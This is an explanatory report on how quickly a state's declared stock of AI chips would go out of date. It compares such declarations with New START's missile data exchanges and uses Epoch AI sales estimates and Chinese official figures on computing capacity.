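# AI hardware turnover and how long a national declaration of computing capacity stays accurate

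## What a compute declaration is and what it would count

In a compute declaration, a state tells other states how many AI chips, or how much computing capacity, it holds. AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The idea comes from arms control. Washington and Moscow have at various times told each other how many missile launchers they had, and those figures went out of date slowly because a launcher stays in service for decades. Figures for AI chips go out of date much faster because manufacturers bring out better chips every year or two and total stocks at least double annually. A total that was correct in January may be badly wrong by December.

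Governments keep most facts about their forces secret, but they disclose some to adversaries because secrecy can also make them less safe. A general staff that cannot tell whether the other side has 500 missiles or 1,500 will tend to plan for 1,500. The other side sees the build-up that follows and plans for more itself. A figure that both sides believe can slow this down. It also gives intelligence agencies something to check. Once a state has declared the number and location of its launchers, a satellite photograph of another launcher elsewhere is evidence of a breach. And if the parties ever want to cap a weapon, they need to agree on how many each already has.

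The same reasoning applies to AI, at least in outline. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from the worry that a state that limits its own AI development may fall behind a rival that does not. States may therefore accept limits only if they can check on each other. They would need to confirm that declared (self-reported) uses of computing comply with the rules, and that there are no large undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centers. A declared total would help reveal undeclared uses in known data centers. If a state declares a million chips and can account for the work of 900,000, its counterpart knows to ask about the other 100,000. A declaration is little use by itself against hidden chips, since a state that hides a data center will also leave its chips out of the total. To find hidden chips, Baker and colleagues suggest intelligence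 agencies, interviews with staff and whistleblower programs, among other methods.

A state might also have good reasons not to declare its compute. If it had few chips, a declaration would reveal a weakness, and if it had obtained some in defiance of another state's export controls, it would be admitting that it had done so. Companies own most AI chips, so a government would first have to get the figures from firms that treat them as commercial secrets. A total also doesn't show what the chips are used for, which is probably the biggest difference from missile launchers, since the same chip can serve a chatbot, a drug company or an army. A rival would learn roughly how much a state could do with AI, but very little about what it was doing.

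### The unit of account

Operators install AI chips by the thousand in data centers, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and fast network links. The chips in one building may be several times as fast as those in the next, so a bare count is a poor guide to capacity. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group that tracks the industry, the common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that was in widest use in 2023 and 2024. The conversion is a single multiplication:

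capacity in H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ an H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

Eight-bit operations are calculations on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a format AI developers now widely use to train and run models. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so each TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. Whether a declaration counts chips or H100e matters a good deal. If an operator replaces 100,000 H100s with 100,000 TPUv7s, the number of chips stays the same, but capacity rises from 100,000 to about 230,000 H100e.

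Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it relies on paper specifications. A peak figure is the rate a chip would reach if it never had to wait. In practice, chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and badly tuned software lengthens the wait, so two chips with the same rating can do quite different amounts of work. A national total also leaves out how the chips are connected. Fifty thousand chips in one well-wired building can train a large model together, but the same number scattered over a thousand offices would be hard to use this way. Still, paper specifications have a large advantage for a declaration because anyone can look them up. Measured performance depends on the task, and to measure it an inspector would need access to machines that companies and armies would rather keep closed.

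An honest declaration would be useful because outsiders can only estimate computing capacity roughly. Epoch AI builds its estimates from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports, and most of its 90 percent confidence intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about one and a half times it. It is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips. These are estimates of each chip designer's sales, and assigning the chips to countries adds further error. The drafters of a declaration would need to decide when a chip starts to count. Epoch AI tries to count chips from delivery, which may be some time before they run in a data center. A state that counted only working chips would report a lower total from the same purchases.

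### Whose chips

A "national" stock of AI chips can mean three things: the chips located in a country, the chips its companies own, or the chips its companies and agencies use, wherever those are. These definitions nearly always give the same count for missile launchers, but they often give different counts for AI chips because customers rent computing power over the internet from data centers abroad.

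In a hypothetical case with three countries, a company from country A owns two data centers. It uses the one in country A, which has 500,000 H100e, and rents all of the other, which is in country C and has 200,000 H100e, to a company from country B. A local company in country B also owns and uses a data center there with 100,000 H100e.

| Basis of the count (H100e) | Country A | Country B | Country C | Sum |
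|---|---|---|---|---|
| Located in the country | 500,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Owned by its companies | 700,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 800,000 |
| Used by its companies | 500,000 | 300,000 | 0 | 800,000 |

The three declarations add up to the true total if all three states use the same basis. If each state chooses its own, the total can be wrong even when every state reports truthfully. If A reports what it owns, B what it uses and C what is on its territory, all three count the rented data center and the sum is 1.2 million H100e. If A reports by location, B by ownership and C by use, none of them counts the data center and the sum omits its 200,000 H100e.

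The difference between where chips are and who uses them is already an issue between the United States and China. In the week of Trump and Xi's November meeting in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. US officials evidently think China's computing capacity extends beyond the chips inside its borders.

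Location is the easiest basis to check, since inspectors can visit a building, satellites can photograph it, and the host government has legal power over the site. Ownership can be traced through company records. Use is closest to what a rival worries about, but rental contracts can change from week to week, and a single data center may serve customers in dozens of countries. A workable declaration would probably start from location and list large foreign rentals separately.

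### Stocks and changes

Whatever the basis, one identity ties the figures together:

closing stock = opening stock + inflows − retirements − exports

The standing stock is everything a state holds on a given date. Inflows are the chips it adds over a period, by domestic production or import. Retirements are permanent removals, for instance when an operator scraps a chip or a fire destroys it. Exports are chips that leave for another state's stock. Suppose a country starts the year with 1,000,000 H100e, adds 1,100,000, retires 40,000 and exports 60,000. It ends the year with 2,000,000. If it left out the retirements, its total would be 2,040,000, which is 2 percent too high. If it missed a tenth of the inflows, its total would be 110,000 too low, an error of 5.5 percent. When a stock grows this fast, errors in counting inflows distort the total more than errors in counting retirements and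 exports. For much the same reason, Epoch AI does not subtract retirements from its totals. It expects the effect to be small because recent shipments make up most of the stock.

The terms of the identity mean different things on each basis. By location, an export is a shipment across a border. By ownership, it is a sale to a foreign buyer, even if the chip never moves. By use, it is the end of a lease. On that last basis, country B in the invented case above would lose 200,000 H100e if its company's contract ran out, and border inspections would not detect the loss.

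States can report a stock through snapshots or notifications. A snapshot gives the whole stock on a fixed date, such as 1 January. A notification reports an event, such as a transfer or a destruction, and is due within a set number of days. New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty of 2010, used both. A snapshot is complete on its date but becomes less accurate as the stock changes. In the example, the January figure is only half the true one by the end of December. Notifications keep pace with events, but they cover only changes, so the recipient needs an opening snapshot to apply them to. If a notification is missed, the running total stays wrong until the next full count reveals the error.

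A declared total becomes inaccurate as new chips arrive and, more slowly, as operators retire old ones. Much confusion about how quickly declarations go stale comes from treating a superseded chip as if it had been retired. A chip is superseded when a newer model replaces it as the best on sale, often years before its operator retires it. This doesn't change the total, because the chip goes on doing the same work. A superseded chip can also still matter enough for a government to control its sale. Nvidia's H200 is now in the company's second tier, but in November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as the most advanced chip that China could buy under license, according to AsiaOne.

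### Where the United States and China stand

No compute declaration between states appears to exist. The nearest thing in current diplomacy concerns AI incidents, not hardware. On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reported that Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first dialogue on AI at that round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

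Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred name for the technology. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), lists the same two items but uses the term AI. The two sides separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

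The incident channel is an unfinished notification system in the sense above. A notification needs a defined trigger and a deadline, and neither government has published them. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, it was also unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A trigger would be easier to define for chips, because the delivery of 10,000 chips to a data center is a matter of fact, while officials can argue at length over whether a model's misbehavior amounts to an incident.

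Before Shenzhen, Bessent expected the dialogue there to cover sharing testing methods as well as the alert channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The outcome of the leaders' meeting on 19 November was more general. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump told NBC that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). A day later, Bessent added the most specific item, that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. By 28 November, neither government had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump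 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). These accounts don't make clear whether the dialogue itself met in November, apart from the leaders' conversation, and none of them mentions a count of chips.

American officials have also set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said in a statement that Stan quotes that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A compute declaration would not regulate anything, and on paper it fits Bessent's wish for transparency quite well. But it would also supply the baseline for a future cap, so opponents of a cap would probably resist it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit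 in Miami.

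## Missile launchers under New START

If the United States and China ever agreed to count AI chips, their negotiators would probably begin with New START, the most recent treaty under which two rivals gave each other exact figures for their most powerful weapons. It had detailed rules for keeping those figures correct. The treaty between the United States and Russia took effect on 5 February 2011 and expired in February 2026. The two countries last exchanged full data in September 2022.

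### What the two sides counted

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total, according to a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nongovernmental group in Washington. A missile launcher is a silo, truck or submarine tube, and it counts as deployed if it holds a missile. In ordinary usage, the bombers count as launchers too. The limit of 800 included empty launchers, such as the tubes of a submarine in overhaul. Without that limit, a state could have kept hundreds of empty silos and filled them in a crisis.

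New START counted the warheads mounted on each missile, which inspectors could check by looking. It counted every bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Bombers don't normally carry nuclear weapons in peacetime, so inspectors would have found nothing to count, and the negotiators settled for an arbitrary number that was easy to apply. Converting chips to H100e from paper specifications would be a similar compromise.

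### Snapshots and notifications

The two countries had until 22 March 2011 to exchange their first full declarations, covering their forces as of 5 February, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*. They then updated the figures every six months, as of 1 March and 1 September. Each country listed how many missiles, launchers and bombers of each type it had at each base, depot and test site. Every missile and heavy bomber also had a unique identifier, a string of letters and numbers that its owner quoted in reports about it and that inspectors could read on the missile or aircraft itself.

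Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged missile counts twice a year and also notified each other of changes in between. Comparisons between AI chips and missiles tend to leave out these notifications. If a missile moved from a depot to a base, or went into a silo or came out of one, its owner had five days to report it. The owner also had to give notice 48 hours before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory and at least 24 hours before a test launch. START I, signed in 1991, had already required notice of each change in the data within five days, with its date and location, according to the treaty text posted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

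*New START expires*, a news article from buzb.uz, puts the total number of these notifications at more than 25,000 over ten years. That is about seven a day, and over a thousand for every six-monthly exchange. The two countries had about 1,560 launchers between them in 2022, so it is also more than one notification per launcher per year. A state with millions of chips couldn't report them one at a time and would have to report whole shipments.

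Officials could use each new snapshot to check the notifications sent since the last one. Suppose Russia declares 540 deployed launchers on 1 September, then reports that it has loaded 12 and emptied 7. American officials should expect 545 on 1 March. If the March figure is 549, either Russia failed to report some changes or somebody miscounted. The identifiers help officials work out which missiles are in question. They could raise the discrepancy in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's standing committee. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, called it "an all-important mechanism" in a Council on Foreign Relations article.

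Inspectors compared the lists with real missiles. Each side could make 18 visits a year, up to ten to bases with deployed weapons and up to eight to sites, such as depots, with only non-deployed ones. Inspectors named the base at short notice. The host then had to stop moving weapons out of it and tell them how many warheads were on each missile there. The inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. Although one missile is a small sample, the host couldn't know in advance which one they would pick, and a single wrong count would have cast doubt on everything else it had declared.

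### Taking a launcher off the list

A launcher left the count only when its owner had destroyed or converted it by an agreed procedure. To eliminate a silo, the owner could excavate it to a depth of at least eight meters, destroy it with explosives to at least six meters, or fill it with earth or gravel. The owner then left the remains visible for a time so that the other side's satellites could photograph them. For a truck-mounted launcher, the owner had to cut off the mechanism that raises the missile, and for a submarine tube it had to remove the hatch. The US Air Force eliminated its stored B-52Gs, an old version of the bomber, by cutting off their tails. The owner gave notice before and after the work, and inspectors could examine what was left.

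Conversion meant altering a launcher so that it could no longer launch nuclear weapons, and it caused one of the longest disputes under the treaty. The United States disabled four tubes on each of its 14 ballistic-missile submarines and converted 41 B-52Hs to carry only conventional weapons. Russia complained for years that it couldn't confirm that the changes were permanent, and the dispute continued after the treaty ended. According to Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, a report on a Russian state news site, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, said in July 2026 that Washington had confirmed it was ready to refit some of its aircraft for nuclear weapons.

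Negotiators on AI would face the same difficulty with chips that an operator has unplugged and put in a warehouse. Somebody could plug them in again within weeks, so it would be safer to keep them in the declared stock until their owner can prove that it has destroyed them. This would be harder to prove than the destruction of a silo was, because satellites cannot photograph shredded chips.

### How much the totals changed

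A six-month-old figure stayed useful mainly because the weapons last so long. The Minuteman III, the only land-based long-range missile in the US force, entered service in 1970. The Air Force had planned to retire it by the mid-2030s, but its replacement, the Sentinel, is years late. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that some Minuteman IIIs might have to stay in service until 2050. Boeing delivered the last B-52H bomber in 1962, and the Air Force expects to fly the type into the 2050s. Both have had new parts over the years, but replacing a missile's motor doesn't change the number of missiles.

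If a state has 700 launchers and each lasts 50 years, it retires 14 a year on average. In the six months between data exchanges, it retires about seven, or 1 percent of the force.

The published totals changed about as slowly as this suggests. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the first figures below. The next set comes from the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011), and the following three come from State Department fact sheets with the same title, dated April 2012, November 2012 and April 2013. The last three rows give the final exchanges before Russia suspended the treaty. Each percentage is the change since the previous exchange.

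| Date | US deployed launchers | Russian deployed launchers | US deployed warheads | Russian deployed warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Feb 2011 | 882 | 521 | 1,800 | 1,537 |
| 1 Sep 2011 | 822 (−6.8%) | 516 (−1.0%) | 1,790 (−0.6%) | 1,566 (+1.9%) |
| 1 Mar 2012 | 812 (−1.2%) | 494 (−4.3%) | 1,737 (−3.0%) | 1,492 (−4.7%) |
| 1 Sep 2012 | 806 (−0.7%) | 491 (−0.6%) | 1,722 (−0.9%) | 1,499 (+0.5%) |
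| 1 Mar 2013 | 792 (−1.7%) | 492 (+0.2%) | 1,654 (−3.9%) | 1,480 (−1.3%) |
| 1 Sep 2021 | 665 | 527 | 1,389 | 1,458 |
| 1 Mar 2022 | 686 (+3.2%) | 526 (−0.2%) | 1,515 (+9.1%) | 1,474 (+1.1%) |
| 1 Sep 2022 | 659 (−3.9%) | 540 (+2.7%) | 1,420 (−6.3%) | 1,549 (+5.1%) |

The median change, ignoring direction, is 1.5 percent for launchers and 2.4 percent for warheads. A stock of AI chips that doubles every year grows by 1.5 percent in about eight days, so a declaration of it would need an update roughly every week to be as accurate as New START's launcher figures were after six months. The largest change in launchers was an American drop of 6.8 percent over nearly seven months in 2011, when the United States was cutting its forces to meet the treaty's limits.

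Warhead totals changed more than launcher totals. Crews can add warheads to a missile or remove them, and unloading a submarine's missiles for an overhaul removes dozens of warheads from the count at once. Some changes between 2013 and 2021 were larger than any in the table. For example, Russia's total fell 12 percent in the six months to September 2017, from 1,765 to 1,561.

Outsiders found these swings hard to interpret because the two governments published far less than they told each other. In *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, the nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen complained that the first public fact sheet had "just six numbers", three for each country. The governments had released much more under START I. When Russia's warhead total rose between 2013 and 2016, American defense hawks took it as evidence of a nuclear build-up. FAS's *New START Data* (2017) attributed the rise to temporary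 fluctuations in a force that Russia was modernizing, not enlarging. Officials who had the notifications could see which bases and missiles were behind the change. The public had only the snapshot totals, which were accurate but led many people to the wrong conclusion.

### Suspension and expiry

The two sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. According to NTI's *New START Treaty*, they were still exchanging notifications in March 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. Moscow said it would keep to the limits, but it stopped supplying the data and notifications the treaty required. The United States responded by withholding its own six-monthly data, its notifications about the status and location of its forces, and telemetry from its missile launches. It published its totals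 once more that May, showing 1,419 warheads on 662 launchers, almost the same as six months before.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. FAS's *The Aftermath* notes that this left the United States and Russia with no treaty limit on their strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. Putin had offered to respect the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), and his administration said it wanted talks that included China. The offer covered only the limits, so accepting it would not by itself have restored the exchange of data.

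New START has no successor. Six months after the treaty expired, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the United States and Russia were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Trump and Xi met Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of their own talks on AI, and the three agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

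China was never a party to New START, and its last formal meeting with the United States on nuclear arms control was in November 2023. A US–Chinese compute declaration might therefore borrow the treaty's rules, but it couldn't rely on the habits that American and Russian officials built over decades of inspections and data exchanges. The Arms Control Association noted one sign that China's position may be shifting: Xi's statement at Shenzhen left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

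### What the last exchange was still worth

The September 2022 figures became less reliable at different speeds. The warhead count was in doubt almost at once. Russia had declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, so adding two to a single missile would have put it over. Early in 2023, the Arms Control Association reported that the United States, without inspections, could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2022, though Washington thought Russia was probably within it at the end of the year.

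Two years later, American officials knew less, but still a good deal. In its report on 2024, the U.S. State Department (2025) could not give any totals for Russia and had lost "a principal means" of learning which weapons Russia had eliminated or converted. It still judged "with high confidence" that Russia had not gone far beyond the limits, according to *State Dept: Russia May Have Exceeded Warhead Limits*, a news story on the report. The department thought Russia had "probably" been close to the warhead limit for most of the year and might have exceeded it.

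Figures for launchers probably aged better than those for warheads. Silos don't move, submarines return to known ports, and a new missile base takes years to build, so analysts can update most of the old list from new satellite photographs. But the photographs can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Data centers pose much the same problem, since a satellite can photograph the building but not the chips inside it. The satellites also have less legal protection than before, because New START's pledge not to interfere with the other side's means of monitoring has lapsed. CFR expects intelligence agencies to feel its loss more in the coming years.

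By December 2026 the last exchange, from September 2022, was more than four years old. Judging by past figures, its launcher totals may still be fairly accurate, as long as neither side has started a large build-up. Russia declared 521 deployed launchers in the first exchange and 540 in the last, a net increase of under 4 percent in eleven and a half years. A stock of AI chips that doubled every year would have grown about nineteenfold between September 2022 and December 2026.

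## How fast the stock of AI chips grows

The comparison with launchers assumed that a stock of AI chips doubles every year. That rate is about right for the number of chips but too low for their computing capacity. In the year to September 2025, the total number of AI chips sold worldwide since 2022 roughly doubled, while their combined capacity more than tripled. Growth has slowed since then, and it differs between the United States and China, so a reporting schedule that suits one country may not suit the other.

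### How Epoch AI estimates sales

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales from the AI computing revenue that the company reports every quarter. It splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using executives' remarks to investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated average price. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI attributes about $23 billion to the B300, then Nvidia's best chip. At about $43,000 each, that comes to 541,000 chips. Each B300 counts as 2.53 H100e, so these sales added about 1.37 million H100e.

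Nvidia's revenue is public, so most of the error in its chip estimates comes from the prices and the split among models. The 90 percent interval for the B300 in that quarter runs from 461,000 to 638,000 chips. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and a model of their production cost. The interval for the TPUv7 in the same quarter runs from 24,000 to 78,000 chips. The upper end is more than three times the lower, compared with about twice for most of the estimates. The Huawei figures come from outside analysts, and the Amazon figures have no interval.

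Nvidia's shipment figures provide one good check on Epoch AI's model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips (mainly the B200 and B300) by October 2025, not counting sales to China. The model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Because it overestimates Hoppers and underestimates Blackwells, its total number of chips is only 2 percent too low. Its total in H100e is about 7 percent too low, because a Blackwell chip counts for two and a half Hoppers. The model's errors for Google and Amazon are probably larger.

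Growth rates are more reliable than totals. If every quarterly estimate is 20 percent too high, the total is also 20 percent too high, but the growth rate is still correct.

### Growth since 2022

Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to quarterly sales in H100e and found that they had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, sales double every seven months. This is the growth rate of sales, which the stock's growth rate approaches if sales grow steadily for several years, but they haven't. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that quarterly sales had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The figure of 3.3 averages over both periods, so it is probably too high for a declaration made now.

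The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly central estimates as they stood in January 2026. The factors in brackets show growth since the previous September.

| Sold since the start of 2022, up to | Chips (millions) | Capacity (millions of H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 Sep 2022 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 30 Sep 2023 | 2.3 (×3.9) | 1.0 (×5.4) |
| 30 Sep 2024 | 9.2 (×4.0) | 5.0 (×4.8) |
| 30 Sep 2025 | 19.3 (×2.1) | 16.5 (×3.3) |

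The earlier factors are too high because the count omits all chips sold before 2022 and includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. The last row is the most trustworthy, and it shows that growth depends heavily on the unit. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the number of chips sold per quarter rose by only 9 percent, but their combined capacity in H100e doubled because buyers switched to more powerful models. A declared number of chips would therefore have stayed accurate longer than a declared total in H100e.

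Later estimates are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e, roughly three times the total a year earlier. The newest annual growth figure in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, from 18 November 2026, is 2.6 times. If the stock grew at that rate throughout 2026, it would reach about 50 million H100e by the end of the year. Broadcom alone shipped TPUs totalling about 2 million H100e in the third quarter, double the second-quarter capacity, although the number of chips rose by only about 65 percent.

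Even H100e may understate the change. In the same November 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for 8-bit operations. A year-old H100e total would therefore be even further from what the hardware can do in practice.

### How often Nvidia replaces its best chip

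Nvidia has released a new generation of AI chips about every two years, with a refresh in between. Except for Rubin's, the dates below come from Epoch AI. The conversion factors come from Epoch AI's sales table.

| Chip | First shipped | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | June 2020 | 0.32 |
| H100 | by October 2022 | 1.00 |
| H200 (refresh) | 2024 | 1.00 |
| B200 | late 2024 | 2.53 |
| B300 (refresh) | mid-2025 | 2.53 |
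| Rubin | by October 2026 | not yet listed |

The refreshes mainly added memory, so they don't change a total measured in H100e, but a new generation changes it substantially. Worldwide sales in H100e rose by 43 percent in the first quarter of 2025, when the B200 arrived in volume, and by only 12 percent in the second. A declaration made just before a new generation ships will therefore go out of date faster than the average rate suggests. Another jump in sales may come soon. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin chips by July but had started shipping them by late October 2026.

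Buyers switch to new chips quickly. The B300 made up most of the capacity Nvidia was selling within about half a year of its release, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Sales of the H100 and H200 fell from about 790,000 chips in the third quarter of 2024 to 127,000 a year later.

### The United States and China

Most of this capacity is in the United States. Epoch AI calculates from customs records and estimates of domestic production that 72 percent of the capacity sold since 2022 ended up there and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. These shares of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 come to about 14 million for the United States and 2 million for China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) instead used a list of more than 500 large systems compiled from public data, and found 75 percent of the listed performance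 in the United States and 15 percent in China. Such lists miss unannounced systems. Federal Reserve staff (2026) charted Epoch AI's data on clusters up to July 2025 and told readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

The best growth figure for the United States comes from the holdings of its largest technology companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in early 2024 and about 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The world total grew about eightfold in those 21 months, so the five companies' holdings grew about ninefold, or 3.5-fold a year. Some of their data centers are abroad, so the stock on American soil may have grown at a somewhat different rate, but it clearly more than doubled each year. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owned roughly 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than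 twice China's total.

China's stock has grown more slowly. Its main legal sources have been Huawei and the weaker models that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. Epoch AI's estimates for these chips add up to 0.48 million H100e by the end of 2024 and 1.09 million a year later, 2.3 times as much. The unit again matters a lot, since Nvidia sold about 1.5 million of one of these weaker models, the H20, but they amount to only about 220,000 H100e. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

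Smuggling makes the Chinese total much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That range runs from about a quarter of the legal supply to about one and a half times the legal supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which makes a separate count, expresses hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate. An honest Chinese declaration would be more useful to Washington than an honest American one would be to Beijing, because much more is already public about American chips.

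### China's official totals

China's government already publishes a national figure, though for the Chinese public rather than another state. In 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has announced the country's "intelligent computing" capacity about three weeks after each quarter ends. It reports the figure in exaFLOPS (EFLOPS). One EFLOPS is a billion billion floating-point operations per second. The ministry counts 16-bit operations, and an H100 can perform about 990 trillion of those per second, so 1 EFLOPS is roughly 1,000 H100e.

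The June 2025 figure comes from Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), and the December 2025 figure from Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). The 2026 figures come from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), Zhou and Tang's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026), and Zhou and Zhao's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026). The September 2025 figure is calculated from the ministry's statement that the total grew by 146 percent over the next 12 months.

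| Date | EFLOPS | Change in the quarter | Millions of H100e (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Jun 2025 | 788 | | 0.8 |
| 30 Sep 2025 | about 1,054 | +34% | 1.1 |
| 31 Dec 2025 | 1,590 | +51% | 1.6 |
| 31 Mar 2026 | 1,882 | +18% | 1.9 |
| 30 Jun 2026 | 2,185 | +16% | 2.2 |
| 30 Sep 2026 | 2,592 | +19% | 2.6 |

On these figures, China's stock grew by a factor of 2.5 in the year to September 2026. Much of that growth came in the last quarter of 2025, when the total rose by half. Since then, the stock has grown at a rate equivalent to a factor of 1.9 a year. It isn't clear why the total rose so much in that quarter. Companies may have switched on a lot of new hardware, or officials may have found machines they had missed before.

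The total of 1.6 million H100e for the end of 2025 is reasonably close to the 2 million from Epoch AI's shares and to the 1.7 million from adding its median for smuggled chips to the legal supply. The agreement is encouraging, but some of it may be luck. The ministry doesn't specify in its announcements which machines qualify, or whether the total includes smuggled or military chips. According to Gao (2026), in *报告指出*, China's National Data Administration used the same figure for December and confirmed the 16-bit format. However, the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put the Chinese total for 2024 at 725 EFLOPS and forecast 1,037 for 2025, as the journalist Gu reported. The ministry's figure for the end of 2025 was about 50% higher than their forecast.

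The ministry collects its data from companies. In *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told the city's data centers with more than 100 standard racks to register on a national platform and update their entries by 13 January 2025. A separate national census followed three months later, covering everything in place at midnight on 31 March. Shanghai's instructions for the census, *关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), are dated 17 April and gave companies until 22 April to reply. Companies had to list their chips, the proportion that were Chinese, and the sites they had built, were building or planned to build. They could not normally correct their answers afterward.

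Companies don't have to report retirements under the census notice, and the published totals don't show them. The totals therefore include retired chips unless companies delete old machines when they update their entries. For now the difference is probably small. Officials would also have to exclude planned sites from the count, since they aren't part of the existing stock.

Zhou and Tang reported that the ministry was building an automated national monitoring system on the same platform. By September the ministry said it was monitoring computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). China could therefore probably produce a declaration at short notice. The United States has no comparable public series, as far as is known, and Federal Reserve staff had to use Epoch AI's data.

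The ministry's 2030 target implies slower growth, but it is better read as a minimum than as a forecast, because an earlier target was far too low. Reaching the new target of 9,800 EFLOPS, reported in TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026), would require growth of only about 37 percent a year from the September total. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) aimed for more than 300 EFLOPS of all kinds by 2025, with 35 percent of it, or about 105 EFLOPS, for AI. The ministry later reported 15 times as much AI capacity. A difference in number format may explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

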